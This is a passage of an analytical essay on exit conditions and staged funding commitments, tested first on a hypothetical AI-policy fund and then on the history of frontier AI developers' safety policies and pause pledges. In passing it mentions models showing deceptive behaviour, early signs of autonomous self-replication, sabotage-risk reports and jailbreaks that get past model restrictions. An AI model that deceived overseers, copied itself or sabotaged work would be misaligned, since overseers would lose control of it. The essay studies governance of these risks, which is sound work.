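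Clifton had already changed jobs because of the argument. Until January 2025 he led the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that people are clueless about whether such work reduces or increases expected suffering, so it made no sense for him to lead the organisation. Part of his new work was making grants for animal welfare, though he thought cluelessness might undermine that too.

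The other members of his research team, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and his successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said the centre's mission should continue. People with access to the same internal research therefore disagreed about whether to carry on.

### The Learning Trap

*The Learning Trap* (2026), an entry that neither won nor was shortlisted, tested the dispute with a simulation. The forum user who posted it disclosed that an AI model, Claude Fable 5, had written the whole essay and its code. The user chose the line of argument and reproduced the results.

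In the main simulation, agents could try any of ten interventions, about half of them harmful, or do nothing. Each try gave the agent a noisy signal of that intervention's true value. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and the essay reports averages over 300 runs.

| Agent | What it did | Average total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise | Acted on a single set of probabilities | 661 |
| Free-picking | Kept many sets, and chose at random among options it could not rule out | 670 |
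| Cautious | Kept many sets, and acted only if an intervention looked good under all of them | 0 |

The cautious agent did not act in any run. It did not know enough to act, and because it did not act, it never learned more. The free-picking agent was just as uncertain at the start but tried things, and by the end it had narrowed its choice from eleven options to one.

In a different simulation, with the feedback removed and only one decision allowed, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni's argument predicts this result.

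The last model compares staying in a familiar field, which yields 1 per round, with trying an unfamiliar one. The new field yields 2 per round if it turns out well. If it turns out badly, the agent loses 50 once and returns to the familiar field. Exploring is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 84% with 10 rounds to play, 34% with 100, 17% with 250 and 9% with 500. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore if there are 500 rounds, because even 15% is above the 9% threshold.

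DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended doing nothing by default, since he thinks impartial reasons favor inaction no more than action. He also argued that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that determine whether an action is good or bad. His last point was that nobody knows how many rounds there will be. The essay's own figures support this, because with 250 rounds the threshold is 17%, and someone whose range starts at 15% can no longer say that exploring is better.

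The assumptions about feedback matter even more for the fund. The agents in the main simulation received evidence directly about what they cared about, could repeat their choices hundreds of times, and could drop a harmful intervention as soon as they recognised it. The fund has none of these advantages. The simulation is a good argument against waiting for certainty where feedback exists, but it does not show that the fund's feedback is good enough.

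### What the five methods can still do

Pre-mortems, red teams and dissenters move possibilities from the catch-all onto the list, but none of them can show how many are left. Twenty new entries might mean that the staff have nearly finished, or that there are hundreds more to find.

Two independent teams can partly estimate how many dangers they have missed, using a technique ecologists use to count fish. If each team lists 20 dangers and 10 appear on both lists, there are probably about 40 in all, of which the teams have found 30. But if the teams share blind spots, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Dangers that neither team could have imagined do not affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out. These limits are a further reason to include people from outside AI policy, who may notice different dangers.

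Putting a probability on harm does not solve the problem either, though it can show how much depends on it. For nearer effects, the fund could find evidence about which row of its table to use by checking, a few years after each grant, whether the development that mattered most had been on its original list. If it was missing for one grant in 20, the 5% row would be a reasonable starting point. If it was missing for one in five, the 20% row would be. The check would cover only effects that had appeared by then. DiGiovanni's summary similarly suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where important new considerations turn up at different rates, to see which methods perform best.

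The methods probably help the fund more in choosing between versions of a plan than in deciding whether to act at all. Suppose a red team finds a loophole in the bill, and closing it would raise the campaign's expected value in the listed futures from 0.075 to 0.125. In the 20% row, the campaign's range was −0.14 to 0.26 and becomes −0.10 to 0.30. Both ranges include zero, so neither version clearly beats doing nothing. But if the unlisted effects are the same for both versions, the improved one is better by 0.04, whatever value those effects are assigned.

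DiGiovanni would question that condition, because closing a loophole could have unforeseen effects over centuries. Over two or three years, the fund can at least look for such effects by asking whether the change would drive away sponsors, provoke new opponents or lead developers to drop tests that the bill doesn't mention.

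## Staged commitments: deciding in advance when to stop

The fund can start spending money before it has settled every question. Committing in stages, with a new decision at each one, lets it catch harm that nobody predicted, which the other four methods cannot do. For example, the staff can notice that developers have cut back their safety tests without having imagined every reason this might happen.

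Noticing helps only if the fund then stops. People who learn that a plan is failing sometimes put more money into it instead.

### Why people keep going

The best-known evidence on escalation of commitment comes from an experiment psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. About 240 students played the chief financial officer of a company whose income was falling. Some chose whether to give an extra $10 million to its consumer or its industrial products, and others were told that somebody else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen products had done either better or worse than the alternative. They then divided another $20 million between the two. Participants gave far more to failing products if they had picked them themselves.

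Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier decisions, and cutting the money would mean admitting a mistake. Other researchers think people see the money already spent as a loss and gamble to win it back, or that they still prefer the option they chose.

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in 2012 and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. Their findings on responsibility are harder to interpret. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points out that the review found no difference between participants who had made the first decision themselves and those whom the experimenter had only told it was theirs. If people escalate to defend their own choices, the participants who had made the decision should have escalated more.

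Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers ran it with 365 Polish speakers and reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that it made no difference who had made the first choice. Participants gave more money to products that were doing well, but this explained only about 1.6% of the variation in their decisions, and responsibility explained practically none. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect (0.26 standard deviations), so it would probably have found one as large as Staw described.

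However, Białek and colleagues did not repeat Staw's request that the students who made the first choice write a short justification of it. They left this out because it was not part of Staw's hypothesis and because writing might help people remember the facts. But defending a choice in writing may be part of what commits people to it. The fund's programme officer has written a whole proposal defending the campaign, so his position is closer to that of Staw's students.

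FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports "partial support" for Staw.

Most of these experiments used imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes three that used real money and a card game based on poker. In the first, 51 people each played 100 rounds against a computer. They could pay to reveal another card, at a price that doubled each time, or quit and keep their remaining points. In half the rounds, the computer made the early bets for them. People were more likely to continue after bets they had made themselves. In the other two experiments, this was true even compared with bets that an algorithm had chosen optimally, so the quality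 of the earlier bets cannot explain the effect.

The effect of responsibility is therefore probably real, but less dependable than Staw's experiment suggested. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay, argues that the convincing cases mostly involve organisations and probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. The invented fund could find it hard to stop even if nobody on its staff were biased. Once the campaign has started, the organisers' jobs will depend on the fund's next payment, and the bill's sponsors will expect the fund to keep its word.

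### The parts of an exit condition

An exit condition needs an observable signal, a threshold, a date, a named person who decides, and an action. Suppose the fund pays $500,000 at the start and holds back $1.5 million until the bill's first committee vote. The director has already written that a party-line vote there would be evidence that the campaign was splitting the parties. She could turn that remark into a vague exit condition or a precise one:

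| Part | Vague | Precise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | The campaign becomes too partisan | Committee members of the minority party who vote for the bill |
| Threshold | Too few of them support it | Fewer than two |
| Date | If things go badly | The day of the vote; if there is no vote by 31 March, the condition applies then |
| Decider | The team | A named board member who had no part in approving the grant |
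| Action | Reconsider the strategy | Keep the $1.5 million, cancel the advertising and offer the money to a research project |

Suppose every member of the minority party votes against the bill. Under the vague rule, the officer can say that two of them were friendly in private, that committee votes are always partisan, and that the team should look again after the floor vote. All of this may be true, and the fund will pay. Under the precise rule, he can make the same points, but he has to persuade someone else to break a rule he accepted in January.

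A threshold matters most when results are ambiguous. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. After bad news, they increased their spending only if their earlier results had been ambiguous. Giving participants a standard for judging the results reduced this escalation. Political campaigns produce mostly ambiguous results, so the fund needs a standard more than a company with weekly sales figures does.

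The action should also give the decider something to do. Białek and colleagues cite research linking escalation to an urge to act after bad news. If the only alternative to paying is doing nothing, paying may look like leadership. Offering the money to a research project might satisfy the same urge, though nobody seems to have tested this remedy.

The fund must put the condition in its agreement with the organisers before it pays anything. Otherwise they may hire staff assuming that the $1.5 million is coming, and the fund will feel obliged to send it.

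A precise exit condition has a drawback, because it gives people a target. The organisers could win two minority votes by letting the sponsors move the testing duty to companies that build applications, the amendment most likely to make the law harmful. The exit condition would then have encouraged the backfire it was meant to prevent. The fund needs a second condition that ends its support if the bill's text changes in that way.

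### What a pilot is worth

The fund could also run a three-month pilot before the campaign begins, at an extra cost of $200,000, to check for signs of backfire. It would show the advertisements to small samples of voters and talk privately to legislators from both parties and to policy staff at the developers. If support splits sharply by party, or opponents start to organise, the fund cancels the campaign.

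The staff's estimates for the campaign were a 0.30 chance of helping, a 0.55 chance of no effect and a 0.15 chance of harm, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5. They now add four assumptions:

- The pilot itself does no good and no harm.
- It costs 0.01 in the same units, roughly what $200,000 would achieve elsewhere.
- It raises an alarm in 70% of the cases where the full campaign would do harm.
- It also raises an alarm in 20% of all other cases.

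The first step is to split each probability by whether the alarm goes off. For example, 70% of the 0.15 chance of harm is 0.105.

| | Would help | No effect | Would do harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm, so the fund stops | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.275 |
| No alarm, so the fund continues | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.045 | 0.725 |

If the fund stops, the campaign has no effect, so only the bottom row counts. The expected value is 0.24 × 1 − 0.045 × 1.5 − 0.01, or 0.1625. That is more than twice the 0.075 expected without a pilot, because the pilot reduces the chance of doing harm by 70% and the chance of helping by only a fifth.

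The gain depends on both a good alarm and the willingness to obey it:

| | Chance of helping that remains | Chance of harm that remains | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pilot | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| The fund obeys every alarm | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.1625 |
| The fund ignores half the alarms | 0.27 | 0.0975 | 0.114 |
| The fund ignores every alarm | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.065 |
| The alarm is a coin toss, and the fund obeys it | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.0275 |

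If the fund ignores half the alarms at random, it stops only 35% of harmful campaigns and 10% of the others. That gives 0.27 − 0.0975 × 1.5 − 0.01, or about 0.114, which loses more than half of what the pilot added. If the alarm is no better than a coin toss, the fund cancels half of all campaigns. Half of the original 0.075, minus 0.01 for the pilot, leaves 0.0275, which is less than the fund would get by running no pilot.

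The pilot can also change which grant looks best. The campaign has a lower expected value than the $2 million research project (0.1) without a pilot, but a higher one if the fund runs a pilot and stops whenever it raises an alarm. The table understates this higher value, because stopping leaves $2 million for the research project. The fund would stop 27.5% of the time, which adds 0.275 × 0.1 and brings the total to 0.19.

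Obeying the alarm will be difficult even when it works this well. Out of every 275 alarms, 105 would come from harmful campaigns, 60 from helpful ones and 110 from campaigns with no effect. The officer can therefore correctly say that the campaign probably won't do harm, since the chance is only 38%. The fund should still stop, because the campaign's expected value after an alarm is (0.06 − 0.105 × 1.5) ÷ 0.275, or about −0.35.

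### Tests of ways to make people stop

Itamar Simonson and Staw tested six remedies for escalation in 1992. As Pala, Vriens and Vennix recount in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, three of them reduced the money people put into a failing option:

- setting minimum targets and agreeing to change course if they missed them
- making people less worried about having to justify themselves
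- telling people that others would judge how they made the decision

People escalated more when they were told that others would judge the results of their first investment. Asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not reduce escalation, so a fund that relies on careful analysis alone may still be at risk.

The findings about accountability have not been replicated. Other researchers repeated that part of the experiment as closely as they could and found that it made no difference whether people expected others to judge their methods or their results. They tried again with a stronger instruction and more participants, and still found no effect. They did not retest minimum targets, the remedy closest to an exit condition.

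Boulding and colleagues tested something similar in 1997, in experiments with senior executives who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* compares five remedies. Neither giving the executives better information nor having them commit to their own stopping rule at launch helped much. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. None removed the bias completely.

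The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether people can usefully set their own limits, possibly because people who write their own rule feel free to reinterpret it. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding and colleagues concluded that managers distort information to justify their commitment. It seems safer for the fund if the programme officer does not write the exit conditions for his own campaign. The red team or one of the dissenters could draft them, and the director could approve them before the first payment.

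A new decider is not a complete solution either. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the idea in a working organisation and found only conditional support. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that people reinvest because they still prefer the failing option. If that applies here, the board member who decides should not strongly favour the campaign and should have had no part in approving it. Dissent may also help, since Greitemeyer and colleagues found less escalation in groups that both began in disagreement and used a devil's advocate.

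Better information may help more if it shows people how a problem arose. Pala and colleagues had students argue for a supermarket's discounting strategy, then told them it was performing badly and asked how much of €1 million they would now invest in it. Students with no help invested an average of €624,000. Those who received a list of factors affecting the business invested €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how the factors influenced one another invested €433,000. Only the difference between the diagram and no help was statistically clear. Even the students without help had cut their investment by about €150,000 after the bad news, and the right amount was unknown.

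Many companies already use staged commitment to develop products. In a "stage-gate" process, a project has to pass a review, or gate, before it gets money for the next stage. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the phone maker Sony Ericsson decided which projects to fund, and found three ways in which projects escalated despite the gates:

1. Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly show that a project's business case was wrong.
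2. Later, when better information was available, people were concentrating on finishing the project and did not update the case.
3. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the project attracted more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely.

Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern in a second company. All three problems could happen at the fund. In January nobody could disprove the officer's estimates, and by March everyone would be busy counting votes. If a bad poll then arrived, the director might join the weekly calls to rescue the campaign, and would soon have a stake in it herself. A fixed threshold helps with the second problem because somebody has to check it on the day, however busy the team is. It helps less with the first, since the fund may not know enough at the start to choose a good threshold.

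Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, found that firms which drop projects during development tend to run more projects, release money in stages, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. These are associations, so they do not show that adopting these practices would make a company better at stopping. But running more projects may help, because a firm with several good uses for its money can see what it loses by continuing with a bad one, while a fund with a single large grant has no such comparison.

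Very little of this research measured whether stopping was right. The card game did, because anyone can calculate the odds from the cards on the table, but it tested causes of escalation, not exit conditions. The experiments on remedies measured how much money people put into a failing option. The studies of companies observed real decisions, which is closer to the fund's situation, but they do not show how cancelled projects would have turned out if continued. There is therefore moderate evidence that preset rules can change decisions, but hardly any that they improve outcomes.

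### Where staged plans go wrong

The pilot calculation assumed that the alarm could detect every kind of harm equally well. Of the staff's 0.15 chance of harm, 0.06 came from provoking opponents and 0.02 from splitting the parties, and both might show up in a pilot. The other 0.07 came from developers relaxing their own precautions after the law passed, and from legislators deciding after a defeat that AI safety is a losing issue. A pilot held before the vote could hardly detect either. If the alarm catches 70% of the first two harms and goes off by chance in 20% of the other cases, the remaining chance of harm is 0.08, and the expected value falls from 0.1625 to 0.11.

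The fund can try to create later chances to stop. It could ask the sponsors for a sunset clause, under which the law expires after four years unless the legislature renews it, and keep some money to pay for an independent review in the third year. This would let legislators correct a law that had led developers to test less, though it would also give opponents a second chance to kill a law that was working. Some harm also appears too late for such a review to catch. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, nobody saw signs of damage until decades after the counsellors had finished their work.

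Supporters can also explain a clear signal away without avoiding the evidence. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) ran three experiments on escalation and found no bias in which information people looked for. Someone can read every report on the committee vote and still decide that this vote was a special case. False alarms are common enough in the staff's model that there will usually be a respectable argument for that view. The fund could allow changes to a threshold only before the result is known, in writing, and with the agreement of the person who would otherwise have to stop the campaign. AI companies that have promised to pause at a certain level of danger face the same temptation to explain a signal away.

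Some steps can't be undone, even if the exit condition is met. The fund can cancel its advertising, but voters will have seen it, and an industry group that has raised $10 million to fight the bill will not return the money. Even a quiet pilot might provoke this opposition if someone on the developers' staff passes on what they heard. Suppose that in half of the harmful cases the pilot catches, it has already done the full damage. That lowers the expected value by 0.0525 × 1.5, or about 0.079, to 0.084, which is hardly better than having no pilot. The fund should therefore take the reversible steps first, testing its messages and settling the text of the bill before it buys any advertising, though this also gives opponents more time to prepare if they find out.

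Finally, the fund might stop a good campaign. In the card game, people who had not made the earlier bets were more likely to abandon a promising hand too soon, so the independent board member could make the opposite mistake to the officer's. Fixed budgets carry a similar risk. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who had set a budget tended to stop once they had spent it, even when spending more would have paid off. *Get fat fast* warns that stage gates may also lead companies to drop projects that could have succeeded, particularly when people underestimated the work at the start.

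The staff can use their own numbers to decide which signals justify stopping. Stopping prevents harm worth 0.15 × 1.5, or 0.225, and gives up benefits worth 0.30. A signal therefore justifies stopping only if it is at least a third more common among campaigns that would do harm than among those that would help (0.30 ÷ 0.225 = 1.33). A week of hostile newspaper articles probably falls short of this threshold, because a campaign that is making progress will attract them too. Early evidence that the bill is doomed is well above it, because in the staff's original table the bill fails in 60% of the futures where the campaign does harm and in only about 7% of those where it helps. By its own estimates, the fund should therefore stop when the bill looks hopeless rather than spend more on saving it, provided there is still time to avoid the damage that a conspicuous defeat would do.

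## What happened to exit conditions in AI safety plans

The fund's exit conditions are invented, but AI developers have published real ones in frontier safety policies, which set out what a company will do if its models become capable of serious harm. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. These policies also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

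Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, which he describes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. In December 2024, Karnofsky wrote that the developer also promises to delay deployment if necessary.

A developer can therefore comply by adding the safeguards and continuing, or by stopping until the safeguards are ready. Adding safeguards takes money and effort, but a company that stops could lose its place in the industry. Anthropic has the longest record, and it has been much better at adding safeguards than at keeping its promise to stop.

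### The original pause condition

Anthropic (2023) called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy and built it around AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. If a test gave a warning, the company would take these steps:

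1. If the next level's safeguards were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and check whether the test was too sensitive.
3. If the test was too sensitive, it would write new ones and update the policy before continuing.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
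5. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

The tests were supposed to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and to leave a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units. The tests should give a warning at 10. A model tested just under 10 could grow to almost 40 before the next test, still a third below the danger point.

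Anthropic's policy was a serious attempt at an exit condition, with a signal, a threshold, a testing schedule and an action. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy's main weakness was that it did not name who would judge whether a test had been too sensitive.

A year later, the company admitted several shortfalls, which it still lists in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days late. More importantly, it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict such a margin with confidence. The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure and allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three.

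That version also made one requirement stricter, so amendments have both loosened and tightened the policy. Anthropic now had to show that a model was safely below each danger threshold or else treat the model as having crossed it.

### A condition that led to action

This burden of proof made a difference in May 2025. Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger the level 3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME article described in a critical forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic activated the stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, even though it did not know that the model was dangerous.

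These included separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with such weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's computers, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite of the policy. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that without something very like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). The work required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to put the work off.

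This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment changed what a developer did, though it comes from an insider with a stake in the answer. It is less clear whether the change reduced the risk, and Karnofsky is unsure that the protections were worth the effort. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk the protections addressed was high.

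Anthropic had also narrowed the safeguard in the same month. Its amended *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer required level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Previously the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that misuse of these weapons capabilities was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but a company has an obvious motive to find such arguments when a requirement is about to apply.

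Anthropic kept another commitment in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, an ability that would have required the company to make a formal case that it had controlled the risk. But it acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

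Both examples show Anthropic doing what it had said it would do. Neither required it to stop training or to give up a product.

### Clauses about rivals

A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and worked with Karnofsky on the original idea, warned in 2023 that the policies could backfire in this way. In a passage that Karnofsky reproduces, METR wrote that such policies could fail to reduce risk "or even increase it" if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not.

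METR suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic began with a much narrower exception. It could imagine loosening its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous.

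Williams and Freund point out that the second version of the policy broadened this exception. By 2025, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The company reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and argue to the US government for regulation.

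OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a similar clause but limits how far safeguards can fall. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Without such a limit, two companies could each cite the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower their own.

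### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

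Karnofsky describes the abandoned promises as "implied" commitments, and regrets that the first policy gave such a strong impression of binding the company. But the 2023 text also said explicitly, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the security measures in place. Readers who took this as a commitment read it correctly, although the company had always kept the right to amend the policy.

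The parts of the exit condition changed as follows:

| Part | 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | All the evidence on whether a model is safely below a threshold | A broad assessment of risk, which may include what rivals are doing |
| Threshold | For autonomy, 50% success on a set of tasks | Described abilities, such as helping novices to make weapons | Described abilities, such as doubling the pace of AI progress |
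| Date | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | After a fourfold rise or six months of other improvements | A published Risk Report every three to six months |
| Decider | Unclear for most steps | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and an outside trust if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Action | Pause until safeguards are ready | Add safeguards or withdraw the model, and pause training of equally capable ones if security is inadequate | Keep existing safeguards and report the risk; delay only in certain situations |

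Over time, the plans stated more clearly who decides, but the action they called for became weaker. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every close competitor can already make such an argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Both conditions depend on facts about other companies that Karnofsky concedes Anthropic will find very hard to establish.

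Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", in remarks quoted by Futurism. The company argued that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Some of the requirements had also become unrealistic. The next level would probably have required protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing development almost as much.

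One reason Karnofsky gives is that declaring a model had crossed the next threshold could have done the company enormous damage, and staff knew this when they assessed the models. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. An exit condition with severe consequences can therefore make people less willing to report that it has been met. Under the new policy, staff can describe a high risk in a Risk Report without automatically triggering a pause.

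Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, make the most careful case against the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than publishing an alarming report. Other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Anthropic also still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should campaign for it harder than it has.

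Even so, their view became more favourable as they studied the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and would rather it admitted this than left in place a promise it would break. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

Karnofsky responds to the worry about imitation by arguing that no frontier company would have slowed down significantly because of such a policy anyway, so admitting this does little harm. He rejects the suggestion that Anthropic should have kept the old promise and used its escape clause when the time came. He expects the public would have been indifferent, and other developers would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Developers may learn the same lesson from the revision.

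### Telling a wise revision from a retreat

There is no sign that Anthropic's separate dispute with the US government caused the revision, though it may have affected the timing. News reports connected the two, and NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* said the US defence secretary had given Anthropic a deadline to open its technology for military use. But Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, and in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco attribute the change to competition.

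Several of the company's reasons were not new. METR had described the problem of competition in 2023, and Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news either. He also admits that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought it would be unachievable to protect models from governments if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had hoped that companies would eventually "figure something out".

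The policy's designers had expected a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models, but Anthropic found a wide grey zone in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. A company that pauses in that zone has little evidence to persuade others to pause too. This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds and tests, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because since 2024 the policy had required the company to act when it could not rule out danger.

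The timing also fits both explanations. Anthropic changed the policy before the burdensome condition applied, which is better than changing it on the day it applied, but its leaders could already see that this might happen soon. The board approved the new version after consulting the outside trust, and nobody outside the company could block it.

On this evidence, the company seems to have changed the tests mostly because it had learned more. Dropping the pause looks more like an admission that the company had promised something it was never likely to do. The decision may still have been right, since a pause by one company might have made the world less safe. But even if the promise was a mistake, breaking it can be a reason to trust the company's next promise less.

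Better records would help settle the matter. Staff estimates of each model's distance from the next threshold, written before and after the revision, would show whether the old penalty had distorted them. Karnofsky has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. If he gave a dated copy to someone outside the company, that person could later check whether those circumstances arose and what Anthropic did.

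The company's future conduct will provide evidence too. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it has failed to meet them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Those goals are easy compared with a pause. It would be stronger evidence if the board refused to approve a Risk Report that justified a release by pointing to rivals' risks. By July 2026 Anthropic had amended the new policy four more times, and one amendment gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

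Conditions can also lose their force without a formal revision. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines conditions people might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, which models have since done. The list is weak evidence because its author chose the triggers after seeing what happened. A real example comes from Anthropic, which in 2023 treated early signs of autonomous replication as a level 3 danger. A year later it decided that abilities at that original threshold did not need level 3 protections. People who revise a threshold know more about what crossing it means than those who set it years earlier, but they also have more to lose.

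### Holding back a model without a preset condition

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because people might use it to exploit software vulnerabilities, as the third part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) notes. This was closer to a real stop than anything the policy had required, but the policy does not seem to have been the reason. Its 2025 version listed cyberattacks only as an ability to keep assessing, with no threshold, and Williams and Freund noticed that the February revision removed the subject.

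Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. So a developer can act on a danger that its exit conditions do not cover. Anthropic had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it saw fit. But outsiders cannot predict such a decision or hold the company to it, and they cannot tell what would have happened if a rival had been about to release a similar model.

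### The 2024 plan, scored two years later

Anthropic's policy at least gave critics a text to compare with its actions. Broader strategies for AI safety often have none. *Have we already lost?* (2026), an essay in several parts by someone who worked on METR's original proposal, reconstructs the plan that the writer and others were following in mid-2024:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting developers to make if-then commitments.
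2. Build AI that is powerful enough to help with research, and learn to align or control it well enough to use it.
3. Use that help to find technical and political solutions.

The writer thinks people put the least effort into the last step and many hoped to improvise it. The second part, *Have we already lost?*, explains what went wrong, and the third describes what went better than expected. The table lists some of the plan's assumptions, the writer's verdicts on them, and invented exit conditions that the plan's supporters could have written in 2024.

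| Assumption or bet in 2024 | Verdict in April 2026 | A condition they could have written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies would accept commitments that allowed for pauses when models became truly dangerous | Voluntary commitments by single companies seem unlikely to hold | If a leading developer drops its promise to pause, move money to campaigns for binding rules |
| There would be enough time | Almost full automation of coding by 2028 is possible | If forecasts of that date move forward by three years, stop funding slow projects |
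| Ambitious research could solve large parts of the problem | No such research programme has paid off in a massive way | If no method works on a frontier model by the end of 2025, halve the funding |
| Improvised safety techniques would work on fairly capable models | They worked further than some people expected | If they fail on two successive models, stop relying on AI to do safety research |

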